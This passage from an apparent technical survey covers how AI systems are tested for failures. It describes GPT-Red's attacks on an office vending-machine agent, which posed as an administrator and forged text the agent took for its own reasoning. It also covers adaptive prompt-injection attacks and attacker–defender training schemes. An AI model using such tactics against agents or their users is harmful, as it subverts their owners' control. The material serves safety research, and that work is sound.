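People also supply realistic situations. Wallace and colleagues used GPT-Red, OpenAI's trained attacker, against an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. They gave GPT-Red a description of the agent, a simulation to practise on and three aims: to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to have the agent order an item worth over $100 and sell it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red achieved all three, and its attack on the real machine relied on posing as a trusted administrator. Finding a working attack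 was an achievement, but people had already worked out which actions would harm the business.

Generators can sometimes find new tactics within a situation that people set up. GPT-Red learned to write text that a defender mistakes for its own earlier reasoning. Wallace and colleagues say this attack was new when GPT-Red found it, though other researchers discovered it at about the same time.

### Why fixed tests can mislead

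Hand-written tests stay the same from one version to the next. This makes them useful for checking that an old fault hasn't returned, but it also lets a system pass them without becoming much safer. Suppose a shop has 100 tests for its chatbot, and the chatbot wrongly grants a refund in 40 of them because the customer claims a manager approved it. The developers add a rule to ignore claims about managers, and the failure count drops to zero. A customer who mentions head office instead may still get the refund. None of the 100 tests will show this, but a tester who sees that the manager claim no longer works would soon try something similar.

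**Adaptive** tests change in response to the system's defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks on 12 published defences for language models. In the original evaluations, attacks on most of these defences had reported success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks reached rates above 90% against most of the 12. The attack methods included reinforcement learning, random search and human-guided exploration, so adaptive tests do not have to come from a trained generator.

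Google DeepMind had a similar experience with Gemini. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) report that defences which worked well against fixed attacks became much less effective once the attacks could adapt to them. The company now runs adaptive attacks continuously against successive versions of Gemini.

A high success rate for adaptive attacks shows that a determined attacker can get past a defence, but not how often ordinary users will have trouble. The rate also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets, so two defences are comparable only if the attacker put the same effort into each.

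The score on a fixed set also depends on where its tests came from. GPT-5.6 resisted every human-written attack in the collection described earlier. When Wallace and colleagues tested it on several sets of GPT-Red's attacks that they had kept out of its training, it resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks, depending on the set. Some of the apparent failures may be scoring errors, but the difference is large.

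A set of successful attacks also reflects the system it was developed against. In another experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine models, then took the attacks that had worked on each model and tried them on the other eight. Many of them failed there. If a company built its test set from one model's failures, a second model might do well simply because it has different weaknesses.

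### GPT-Red and human attackers

In late 2025, people took part in a challenge to write indirect prompt injections, which are attacks hidden in material an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page (Dziemian and colleagues, 2026). Wallace and colleagues took scenarios from the challenge and had GPT-Red replace the human-written attacks with new ones against GPT-5.1. They also tested GPT-5.5, the model from which they had trained GPT-Red.

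When GPT-5.5 wrote one attack without trying it on the defender, it succeeded about as often as the human attackers. It did much better when it could try attacks on the defender and revise them. GPT-Red, which could also test and revise its attacks, had the highest success rate, substantially above that of the human attackers.

Some of GPT-Red's lead over people therefore comes from practising on the defender, which also helped a model with no special training as an attacker. Wallace and colleagues found further support for this in a separate experiment, where they gave a different untrained attacker the same number of tries either as independent attempts or as a sequence in which it could see the earlier results. The attacker succeeded on more of the test cases when it could see earlier results, and this advantage grew with the number of tries. A fair baseline for a trained attacker is thus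 an untrained model that can also learn from its attempts within a session.

GPT-Red still beat that baseline. In the challenge scenarios, it succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 after the same number of tries on the defender. Wallace and colleagues also gave both models ten tasks in which they had to make a coding agent leak data, and ran each model three times. The two made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-Red kept finding attacks on the harder ones after GPT-5.5 stalled. Ten tasks is a small sample. The comparison also counted the text that each attacker produced but not the computing power used to train GPT-Red, which was about as much as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models used. That much training is easier to justify for a company that will use the attacker on many products than for someone who has only ten tasks to test.

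The comparison with people is narrower than the headline result suggests. GPT-Red had trained against a range of earlier OpenAI models, possibly including GPT-5.1, so it may have learned how the defender tends to respond. The challenge also set the scenarios and the attackers' goals in advance, so the comparison covered only the writing of attacks. Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red is not better than people in every respect, because people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that it misses.

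## From failures found to failure rates, and when to stop testing

The better a learned generator gets at finding failures, the less its success rate reflects how often the system fails in use. Suppose 0.01% of the inputs in the use distribution come from one difficult region, such as sharp bends on wet roads. The system fails on 40% of the inputs there and on none elsewhere. A generator that has found this region might draw half its tests from it. The system then fails on 20% of the tests (0.5 × 0.4) but on only 0.004% of the inputs in use (0.0001 × 0.4), or one in 25,000. Taking the 20% as the failure rate in use would overestimate it by a factor of 5,000.

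### Weighting each failure by its probability in use

**Importance sampling** corrects for this by giving less weight to failures that are rarer in use than in testing:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) · Σ c(x) · p(x) / q(x)

The sum runs over the n tests. For each test x, c(x) is 1 if the system failed and 0 if it didn't, p(x) is the probability that x occurs in use, and q(x) is the probability that the generator produces x.

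In the example, about 500 of 1,000 tests fall in the difficult region and 200 of them fail. If the generator picks inputs within the region in the same proportions as in use, each failure has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002. The 200 weights add up to 0.04, and dividing by the 1,000 tests gives the correct rate of 0.004%. The standard error is about 6% of this estimate. Random testing from the use distribution would need around six million runs to be as precise.

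The estimate is this precise only if the system never fails outside the region. The other 500 tests represent 99.99% of use, so each has a weight of about 2. A single failure among them would raise the estimate by 0.2 percentage points, which is 50 times the original estimate. But if the system failed on 0.1% of ordinary inputs, 500 tests would miss every such failure 61% of the time, and the estimate would then be 26 times too low. Importance sampling is unbiased, meaning that its estimates average to the true rate over many repetitions, but a single estimate can still be far off.

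The formula is valid only if the generator has some chance of producing every input on which the system could fail in use. A generator with mode collapse may be unable to produce some of these inputs, and then running more tests won't help. One precaution is to draw some of the tests directly from the use distribution. If a tenth of them come from there, q(x) is at least a tenth of p(x), so no weight can exceed 10.

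The tester also needs to know p and q. For WOGAN, q is the probability of generating a particular road, which would be very difficult to calculate because of the neural network and surrogate filter. q also changes as the generator learns. A language model assigns a probability to each prompt it writes, but nobody knows p, the probability that a user would type that exact prompt. A company could count how often its customers ask about refunds and weight all refund tests by that figure. However, the generator looks for the refund requests most likely to cause failures, so its failure rate on refund requests would still be too high.

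In aviation and driving, researchers can model p from recordings of real traffic. In robotics experiments, the simulator often defines p. Much of the work on failure rates comes from these fields.

### Searching for the most likely aircraft failures

Aircraft collision avoidance systems tell pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (*Adaptive Stress Testing*, 2018) tested prototypes of one such system, ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to replace the existing one, TCAS. They looked for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

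A search for any failure at all can produce useless results. In driving, for example, an oncoming car can always swerve into your lane at the last moment, and no software in your car could prevent the crash. **Adaptive stress testing** therefore searches for the most likely failure. At each step of a simulated encounter, a learning program chooses the pilots' next movements x in the current situation s and receives a reward of

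log p(x | s)

where p(x | s) is the probability of those movements according to a model of how pilots fly. At the end, a near collision earns a fixed bonus, while a miss costs a penalty equal to the closest distance between the aircraft.

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities. A near collision that takes three movements, each with a 1 in 10 chance, scores −6.9 before the bonus. One that takes a single movement with a 1 in 10,000 chance scores −9.2, so the program ranks the first higher.

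ACAS X came as a compiled program whose internal state was hidden, so Lee and colleagues had the learning program choose the simulator's random seeds, which determined the pilots' movements. The learning program could return to a promising moment by replaying the seeds that had led there.

The two-aircraft test used 100 starting positions from a model based on US radar data, with 2,000 simulations run from each. The search found near collisions from 18 of the 100 positions. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random simulation found none. With three aircraft, the search succeeded from 25 of 100 starting positions.

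The 18% is far above the failure rate because the search started from dangerous positions and then chose the worst plausible movements. A later version of ACAS X had near collisions in 0.017% of about six million randomly simulated encounters.

The failure rate can be much higher than the probability of the most likely failure, because many unlikely failures can add up. A thousand different sequences of movements, each with a one-in-a-million chance, together contribute 100 times as much to the rate as one sequence with a one-in-100,000 chance.

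Probabilities still help engineers decide which failures matter. Many of the failures Lee and colleagues found required very unusual flying, such as one aircraft turning hard while the other descended fast. Some were even less likely in reality than in the model, because the simulator left out the early warnings that real pilots receive about nearby traffic. A more important failure involved three aircraft that sent each other conflicting messages, after which ACAS X told all three to climb at the same rate. The developers already knew about it and were working on it.

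The 2025 review *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* reports that researchers have applied adaptive stress testing to flight management systems, self-driving cars and language models. It recommends estimating failure rates by importance sampling, with encounters biased towards near collisions. It adds that neither technique can guarantee performance, because either may miss some scenarios.

### Learning from weaker versions of the same system

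Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, estimated failure rates for a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand. After training, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A surrogate trained on 300,000 such episodes, as many as the humanoid's training had used, would have only about three falls to learn from.

They trained the surrogate on falls from the humanoid's training instead, when it fell much more often. The surrogate predicts f(x), the probability of a fall, from the starting position and the stage of training. This works only if early and late versions of the humanoid fall for related reasons. The scale of the predictions can be wrong, though, because a surrogate whose values are all ten times too high still ranks the same positions as the most dangerous.

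To find a failure, Uesato and colleagues drew many starting positions from the use distribution and ran the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, f(x). To estimate the failure rate, they drew positions the same way but ran each with probability √f(x). A position with a prediction of 0.01 had a 10% chance of being run, and one with a prediction of 0.0001 had a 1% chance. They counted each fall as 1/√f(x), averaged over all the runs, and multiplied the result by the share of positions that were run.

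This is importance sampling, but p(x) cancels out of the weights, so the tester only needs to draw inputs from the use distribution. Someone with a log of real prompts could test a language model in the same way, although the test would cover only the prompts in the log.

The surrogate found a fall after a median of 33 episodes, about 3,100 times fewer than random testing needed. The time saving was smaller, from an average of 77 hours with random testing to 76 minutes with the surrogate, 70 of which were spent training it. With the surrogate, estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence, took only 34 times fewer episodes than with random testing. Estimating the rate is harder than finding one failure because the estimate has to account for every kind of failure.

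The estimates were precise enough to help choose between versions. Out of 50 versions of the humanoid, 36 never fell during random testing, so random testing could not rank those 36. Selecting with the surrogate-based estimates led to a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would have selected.

The main danger is that the surrogate underestimates the risk at a position where the humanoid often falls. Tests will then rarely include that position, and most estimates of the failure rate will be too low. Uesato and colleagues made their surrogate predict higher risks for unfamiliar positions. They also suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones and relying on the random tests if these find several failures. This takes at most twice as much testing as random testing alone.

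Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022), in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, independently tested the surrogate on a car trained to brake for obstacles and found that its performance varied a lot between training runs. They attribute this to the car's uneven improvement during training, which made its earlier failures a poor guide to its later ones. They added a generative model that learns the distribution of known failures and updates it as the search finds new ones. In their harder scenario, random testing needed 22,252 episodes on average to find a failure, the surrogate needed 36, and the two models together needed 5. They measured how quickly each method found failures but did not estimate failure rates.

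### Traffic that learns to test a car

A driving test lasts many steps, and other cars can behave differently at each one. A test's weight is the product of the weights of its steps, so if a generator changes the behaviour of all the other cars at every step, the weights of the tests vary so much that the estimated failure rate becomes useless.

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) dealt with this by changing very little of the simulated traffic. Most simulated cars drive as real cars do in recorded traffic. At selected moments, a neural network sets the probability that one car makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in front of the car under test. Suppose drivers in that situation cut in 0.01% of the time and the network raises this to 10%. If the car cuts in, the weight of the test is multiplied by 0.001.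 If it doesn't, the weight is multiplied by 0.9999 / 0.9, or about 1.11. The weight doesn't change at steps where the network doesn't intervene.

Training such a network is hard because most driving is uneventful. In one experiment, Feng and colleagues trained a network to cause as many crashes as possible. Their approach, dense reinforcement learning, discarded the 99.3% of time steps that had no bearing on safety. The network learned to cause crashes, while ordinary reinforcement learning, which used all the steps, made no progress.

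To estimate crash rates, they rewarded the network for making the estimates more precise. They first collected training data from the learned traffic as it improved. Crashes became more common during training, but the resulting tests underestimated the car's crash rate. Their analysis showed that the training data should come mostly from behaviour that the learned traffic seldom produces, so they switched to a fixed way of collecting the data.

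The corrected method worked well in simulation. On a two-lane highway, the car under test crashed in 0.32% of 400-metre drives in the learned traffic and in 0.000016% of drives in ordinary traffic. After weighting, the estimate from the learned traffic agreed with the one from ordinary traffic within the precision of the experiment, which was limited because the 234 million ordinary drives contained only about 37 crashes. The same learned traffic also gave an accurate estimate for a second driving system without retraining.

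The table compares how many tests random and guided testing needed, but leaves out training. Uesato and colleagues aimed to get within a factor of three of the true failure rate, while Feng and colleagues aimed for a margin of error of 30%. The first two rows are medians over five trained agents.

| Experiment | Aim | Random tests | Guided tests | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues, driving | Find one failure | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
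| Uesato and colleagues, humanoid | Find one failure | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Uesato and colleagues, driving | Estimate the rate | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Uesato and colleagues, humanoid | Estimate the rate | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |
| Feng and colleagues, two-lane highway, 400 m | Estimate the rate | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Feng and colleagues, three-lane highway, 25 km | Estimate the rate | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
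| Feng and colleagues, roundabout | Estimate the rate | 8.9 million | 3,800 | 2,400 times |

Feng and colleagues also tested a real car on two tracks, adding virtual traffic to what its sensors detected. They needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other to reach a margin of error that would have taken more than 20 million tests in ordinary traffic. This is their largest speed-up, but nobody could run 20 million tests to check the estimates, so the evidence that the weighting is accurate comes from the simulations.

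The method's estimates are unbiased only relative to the model of ordinary traffic. Feng and colleagues varied the road layout and the movements of other vehicles but left out conditions such as weather, so their crash rates exclude crashes caused by ice. A later paper, *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024), also uses dense reinforcement learning. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites dense reinforcement learning as evidence that learning-based methods can expose a vehicle's failures.

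### How different can the two failure rates be?

Without weights, a tester can still limit the gap between the failure rate in tests and the rate in use by comparing the two input distributions. For a fixed system, the gap is at most the **total variation distance**:

TV = ½ · Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

The sum runs over all possible inputs. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no inputs in common. The gap equals this distance when the system always fails on inputs that are more common in testing than in use, and never on the others. The gap can be larger if the system treats the same input differently in the two settings, as it might if it can recognise tests.

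In the opening example, the distance is 0.5 − 0.0001, or about 0.5. The bound then implies only that a system with a 20% failure rate in testing has a failure rate between 0% and 70% in use. Even a small distance matters when failures are rare. If the distance between last year's traffic and this year's is 0.01, a car that failed in 0.1% of last year's situations could fail in up to 1.1% of this year's.

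A tester can't calculate the distance directly without knowing p and q, but can train a classifier to distinguish test inputs from real ones. With equal numbers of each, the best possible classifier has an accuracy of

½ · (1 + TV)

An accuracy of 75% on new examples therefore shows that the distance is at least 0.5, apart from sampling error. It doesn't show that the failure rates differ, because the classifier may rely on something harmless, such as the way dates are written.

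An accuracy of 50% doesn't show that the distributions are the same, since a better classifier might tell them apart. The classifier's accuracy can therefore show that the distance is large but not that it is small, and the tester needs a small distance to get a useful bound. Even with the best possible classifier, measuring accuracy on 10,000 examples leaves a standard error of about 0.01 in the distance, which is too large to support a claim about a failure rate of 0.1%.

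### Tests chosen against one system are unfair to it

Selected tests can also distort comparisons between systems. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of inputs, and their failures are independent. A tester collects inputs on which the first model fails, then runs both models on them. The first fails every time and the second fails 10% of the time, so the first looks ten times worse even though the two are equally reliable.

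Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this effect with 18 language models from before the chatbot era. For each model, they removed the questions that were easy for it from four question sets, then ran all 18 models on the questions that remained.

Filtering with stronger models made the tests harder for nearly every model. On one set, most models answered 80% to 90% of the original questions correctly, but none exceeded 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The models' ranking also depended on which model did the filtering. Almost every model fell several places when the filter used the same pretrained model as it did, and none rose. The rankings were unstable partly because the scores after filtering were so close that a few questions could change the order.

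The filtered tests also contained more questions that human annotators had disagreed on. Some of these may be difficult, but others may be ambiguous or have a wrong answer marked as correct. Selecting for failures therefore also selects for the scorer's mistakes, even when no generator is being trained.

Phang and colleagues recommend running a wide range of models and not judging a test's difficulty by the model used to select it. Another remedy is to search equally hard for each system's failures. To compare ACAS X with TCAS, Lee and colleagues ran both systems on the same random seeds and searched for cases where only one failed, first targeting ACAS X and then TCAS. Each search used 2,700 starting positions. They found near collisions that occurred only under ACAS X from 10 positions, and only under TCAS from 22. This agrees with random simulations in which ACAS X was safer, but the ratio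 of 10 to 22 does not estimate how much safer it is.

### What a clean run of tests proves

If a system's failure rate is p, 3/p random tests have about a 95% chance of finding a failure. So after n random tests with no failures, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 3,000 tests, the limit is 0.1%.

Showing that a very safe system's failure rate is low enough takes an impractical number of runs. Uesato and colleagues imagine a company that decides one crash caused by its car outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of safe driving. To show that the crash rate is below one in 100 million miles, the company would need about 300 million miles without a crash.

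The bound applies only to the distribution the tests came from. In the opening example, suppose the developers fix the fault and all 1,000 new tests pass. The 500 tests inside the difficult region put an upper bound of 0.6% on its failure rate, so failures there make up at most 0.00006% of use. The 500 ordinary tests give the same bound for nearly all of use. More ordinary tests would therefore lower the bound on the overall failure rate far more than extra tests of sharp bends would.

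The tests also need to come from one unchanging distribution. A generator that learns after every run keeps changing the distribution, so the tester should freeze it and draw a new batch. After a change to the system, the count has to start again, because the earlier runs tested a different version. The tester also can't keep going until a long enough streak of passes appears, because a system that fails once in 1,000 tests will eventually pass 3,000 in a row.

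### Estimating how many new failures remain

When testing finds failures, the tester may want to know whether to keep looking for new kinds. A **discovery curve** plots the number of different kinds of failure found against the number of tests run. The curve usually rises quickly and then levels off as most tests repeat known failures.

Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species in a forest they haven't yet seen. *STADS* (2018), Böhme's framework for treating software testing as species discovery, borrows their methods. A "species" can be any category of behaviour the tester wants to count, such as a kind of failure or a part of the program that an input reaches.

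*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains how to use the **Good–Turing estimate** in this framework. In its simplest form, the probability that the next test reveals a new species is about

(number of species seen exactly once) / n

Suppose 1,000 tests have found 12 kinds of failure, three of them only once. The chance that the next test finds a new kind is then about 0.3%. The kinds seen only once show how often tests still turn up rare failures. If all 12 kinds had appeared more than once, the estimate would be zero.

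The estimate can also help when no test has failed. If the tester counts each part of the program that inputs reach as a species, and an error as another species, the first error would be a new discovery, so an error is at most as likely as any new discovery. If five parts have each been reached by exactly one of 10,000 tests, the estimated chance that the next test exposes an error is at most about 0.05%.

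All of this assumes that the tests all come from the same distribution, which isn't true of adaptive search. *STADS* discusses the problem for feedback-directed fuzzers, programs that generate huge numbers of inputs and use the results to choose new ones. When such a fuzzer reaches a new part of a program, it tries many variations of the successful input, which can lead to a surge of discoveries. An estimate made just before the surge would be too low. *STADS* leaves correcting this bias to future work.

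A learned generator can also make the estimate too low through mode collapse. Suppose its first 1,000 tests find ten kinds of failure, five of them only once, and its next 1,000 all repeat the most common kind. The discovery curve flattens after the first 1,000 tests, and the Good–Turing estimate falls from 0.5% to 0.25% for all 2,000 tests and is zero for the second 1,000 alone. The system hasn't changed, and the estimate fell only because the generator stopped producing other kinds of test. Freezing the generator and drawing a new batch makes the estimate valid for that generator, but another generator, or the same one retrained from a different starting point, may still find new kinds of failure.

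## Training the system and the generator against each other

The simplest way to fix the failures a search finds is to train the system on the inputs that caused them. But the system may then learn to handle only those inputs, like the shop chatbot that stopped accepting claims about managers but still accepted claims about head office. A generator has a similar problem when it trains against a frozen system. Once it finds a trick that works, nothing forces it to find another, and the trick may depend on a quirk that other systems don't share.

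Developers train the system and the generator against each other to deal with both problems. When the generator finds a way to make the system fail, the system learns to resist it, and the generator then has to find another.

Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TriPlay-RL*, tested how much this matters for the generator by training attackers with and without a learning opponent, and with and without a penalty for repeating earlier attacks. In the table, variety is one minus the average of word overlap and embedding similarity. Both targets are open models with about 8 billion parameters, and Nemotron-Nano is much easier to attack than the other.

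| Defender and judge | Penalty for repetition | Variety | Success on Nemotron-Nano | Success on Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Yes | 0.588 | 85.4% | 6.6% |
| Learning | No | 0.514 | 90.9% | 6.0% |
| Frozen | Yes | 0.156 | 95.1% | 2.8% |
| Frozen | No | 0.004 | 98.2% | 0.2% |

Without a learning opponent or the penalty, the attacker wrote almost the same attack every time, which nearly always beat the easy target but almost never the harder one. A learning opponent preserved far more variety than the penalty did. But variety alone did not make the attacker strong, since even the best one succeeded only 6.6% of the time against Llama-3.1. The variety may also fade with longer training, as *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* found that updating the target only delayed its loss.

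### Self-RedTeam: one model in both roles

In Liu and colleagues' Self-RedTeam method, a single language model plays both attacker and defender. Each game starts from a seed prompt, a plainly worded request from the public WildJailbreak collection. Half of the 26,000 seeds are harmful, and the rest are harmless but similar in form, such as a request for a program that reads public government files instead of one that deletes government files.

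The attacker rewrites the seed prompt, trying to make a harmful request look innocent or a harmless one look suspicious. The defender then answers the rewritten prompt. In both roles, the model first writes out some reasoning that the other role never sees. Half of the seed prompts go straight to the defender, so that it also trains on unmodified requests.

The judge is WildGuard, a classifier with 7 billion parameters. It decides whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. The defender gains or loses points for the harmfulness of its answer, and again for refusing or not refusing when it should. With one point for each, the scores are:

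| Prompt | Answer | Harm | Refusal | Defender's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmful | Safe, but not a refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Harmless | Safe and not a refusal | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmful | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The game is zero-sum: the attacker's score is the defender's with the sign reversed. If every prompt were harmful, a defender could get the maximum score by refusing everything. When half the prompts are harmless, refusing everything averages 1 point, while a defender that can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones averages 2.

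Two further rewards are separate from the zero-sum score. Both roles earn the first for using the required format, and the attacker earns the second if the rewritten prompt matches its seed in being harmful or harmless. Without the second reward, the attacker could turn every seed into a harmful request, and the defender would again have no reason to answer anything.

Because one set of weights learns from opposite scores, Liu and colleagues normalise the scores of each role separately. They subtract the role's own average and divide by its own standard deviation:

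normalised score = (score − average for that role) / (standard deviation for that role)

Suppose the defender's scores in a batch run from 0 to 2 and average 1, so the attacker's run from −2 to 0 and average −1. The pooled average is 0, which is also the score of the attacker's best attack and the defender's worst answer. Training against that average would discourage nearly every attack and reinforce nearly every answer, whatever their quality. With separate averages, the best attack is one point above the attacker's average. Liu and colleagues found that averaging each role's scores separately was critical for learning both roles in one model.

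### What the safety theorem proves

Liu and colleagues prove that if the two players reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own strategy, the defender answers every possible prompt safely. The theorem concerns a simplified game with the objective

min over attackers, max over defenders of E[r(prompt, answer)]

where r is −1 for an unsafe answer and at least 0 for a safe one. A refusal counts as safe but unhelpful and scores exactly 0.

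The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at equilibrium the defender gives an unsafe answer to some prompt. The attacker could send that prompt every time and bring the average score down to −1. Since the attacker cannot improve at equilibrium, the score must already be −1. But then the defender could raise the score to at least 0 by refusing everything, so the pair was not an equilibrium.

The argument is valid for the simplified game, but it uses "safe" to mean only that the judge's score is at least 0. A defender at equilibrium may still produce kinds of harm that the judge fails to detect.

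The proof also assumes that the defender gives one fixed answer to each prompt, whereas a language model normally samples its answers. For example, the defender might respond to a prompt that the attacker never sends with a good answer worth 0.5 in 99% of cases and an unsafe answer worth −1 in the other 1%. The average score for that prompt is 0.485. If the score at equilibrium is 0, the attacker gains nothing by switching to this prompt, so the defender can still have a chance of answering it unsafely at equilibrium.

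The training rewards don't quite match the theorem either. In the table above, a harmful answer to a harmless prompt scores 0, the same as a refusal, so a score of 0 no longer implies safety. This happens only if the two kinds of points have equal weight, but a clever attacker would look for such cases. An appendix to the paper tries to extend the theorem to the other rewards by treating them as limits on what each player may do. One limit forbids the defender from refusing harmless requests, which rules out the refuse-everything strategy that the proof relies on. A defender that refused harmful prompts and safely answered harmless ones could replace that strategy in the proof, but assuming that the model can become such a defender means assuming most of what the training is supposed to achieve.

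The theorem also doesn't guarantee a useful defender. If even one prompt has no answer that scores better than a refusal, there is an equilibrium in which the attacker always sends that prompt and the defender refuses everything. The defender can't score above 0 on that prompt, and the attacker can't push a refusing defender's score below 0 by sending a different one.

Liu and colleagues state that the theorem describes an equilibrium but does not guarantee that training will reach one. Their trained models were still some way from equilibrium.

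### Results against training one side alone

For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained a defender alone on a fixed set of attacks. They also tried adding some supervised training to each method, using the original model's answers to everyday requests. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Both attack columns show the share of prompts that led to a harmful answer. The last column measures conversational quality by how often another model rated the answers above those of GPT-4o.

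| Training | WildJailbreak attacks | HarmBench attacks | Win rate against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 13.1% | 36.9% |
| Defender alone | 51.4% | 8.3% | 22.5% |
| Both roles | 27.2% | 4.6% | 21.0% |
| Defender alone, with ordinary answers | 50.5% | 8.4% | 35.5% |
| Both roles, with ordinary answers | 37.2% | 6.4% | 38.1% |

Co-training was clearly better than training on fixed attacks. The defender that trained alone soon became almost perfect on its training attacks, but not on other collections. Both kinds of reinforcement learning damaged conversational quality. Mixing in ordinary answers repaired it, but also lost some of the co-trained model's safety gains. Co-training added little time, since both methods took about three and a half hours on a similar model with ordinary answers mixed in.

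They also trained an attacker against a frozen defender. GPT-4o sorted the attacks using a list of 35 tactics. One tactic accounted for 86.3% of this attacker's attacks, while no tactic accounted for more than 30% of the co-trained attacker's.

The co-trained defender remained vulnerable to a kind of attack it had not trained on. Self-RedTeam's games last only one message each. X-Teaming, a method that spreads an attack over several messages, succeeded on 76% of attack goals before co-training and 66% after.

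### Separate models, and a judge that learns too

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, object to Self-RedTeam's two main features, its shared weights and its zero-sum reward. They argue that a model able to write harmful attacks when asked is already unsafe as a defender, so the two roles need separate weights. They also argue that a zero-sum reward makes the attacker's job too easy. An attack that makes the defender produce gibberish earns the full reward because the defender has failed, even though finding such an attack is useless.

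In their method, AdvGame, the attacker tries to make the defender mistake a harmful request for a harmless one, or the reverse. It earns its reward when the defender complies with a request built from a harmful seed or deflects one built from a harmless seed. Gibberish earns no reward because it causes neither mistake. The judge picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, which Paulus and colleagues consider more reliable than giving each answer a score. The attacks and answers used in training come from copies of the two models whose weights are a running average of each model's recent weights, so a sudden change in one model reaches the other gradually.

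They then removed these features one at a time. The figures are the share of attacks that succeeded against a Qwen2.5-7B defender.

| Version of AdvGame | WildJailbreak | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 8.5% | 4.7% |
| Attacker does not learn to attack | 16.6% | 5.1% |
| Judge scores answers one at a time | 30.8% | 14.1% |
| No averaging of weights | 49.5% | 19.9% |

Training the attacker helped less than the other two features did, and it made almost no difference on HarmBench. The untrained attacker still wrote new attacks for every seed, so it was a stronger opponent than the fixed set Liu and colleagues used for their comparison. Some of the benefit they found may therefore have come from a steady supply of new attacks rather than from the attacker adapting.

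AdvGame covers only attacks in readable language. On the Qwen model, it did slightly worse than Self-RedTeam against GCG, which uses the model's internals to build strings of odd characters. GCG attacks succeeded 25.3% of the time against AdvGame and 23.4% against Self-RedTeam. AdvGame did far better against PAIR, which rewrites its attacks in ordinary language and succeeded 7.2% of the time, compared with 37.2% against Self-RedTeam.

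In TriPlay-RL, Tan and colleagues also train the judge, and the three models take turns learning. The defender scores −1 for an unsafe answer, 0 for a refusal, and +1 for an answer that is safe and helpful. This rewards the defender for offering whatever safe help it can, whereas Self-RedTeam scores a safe answer to a harmful request below a refusal.

A judge that learned only from the defender's answers and its own verdicts could drift, with nothing to correct it. Tan and colleagues therefore train the judge on labels chosen by a vote among several outside models. During training, the largest defender's failure rate on the JailBreakBench attack set fell from 31.5% to 4.6%. Accuracy at sorting answers into the three classes rose from 97.0% to 98.2% for the 14-billion-parameter judge, but from 48.2% to only 56.2% for the 4-billion-parameter one. Many of the rewards given to a defender trained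 with the smaller judge were therefore based on misclassified answers.

### GPT-Red's training loop

These experiments used small open models and took from a few hours to two days. OpenAI's GPT-Red, described by Wallace and colleagues in July 2026, used about as much computing power as the company's recent models needed for all of their reinforcement learning. Its training repeats seven steps:

1. Pick a task for the defender, with its conversation and files, and pick one of several defenders.
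2. Choose where the attack will go, usually in the output of a tool, and give the attacker a goal such as deleting all the files.
3. Let the attacker experiment on the defender until it submits a final attack. Discard the trial runs.
4. Check that the attack follows the rules, and give it a reward of 0 if it doesn't.
5. Insert the attack and let the defender continue its task from that point.
6. Score the attacker on its goal and the defender on its original task.
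7. Update both models by reinforcement learning.

The attacker's and defender's rewards are usually not exact opposites. If the defender ignores the attack but fails to finish its task, it earns nothing for the task, and the attacker hasn't reached its goal either. Scoring the task also prevents the defender from winning by refusing to work, as harmless prompts do in Self-RedTeam.

In the third step, the attacker writes its attack to a file and calls a tool that runs the defender on it. The tool can return everything the defender did, comments from judge models, and often the probabilities the defender gave to its words. The attacker can also write programs to produce variations of its attack. In one task with a secret PIN, GPT-Red used the tool to rule out groups of possible numbers until only the right one was left.

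Early versions of the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks when they trained against only one defender. Wallace and colleagues found that a varied group of defenders, each resistant to different attacks, pushed the attacker to probe each opponent for its particular weakness. GPT-Red itself trained against OpenAI models up to and including GPT-5.5. It also trained on some ordinary tasks so that it would keep its general skills.

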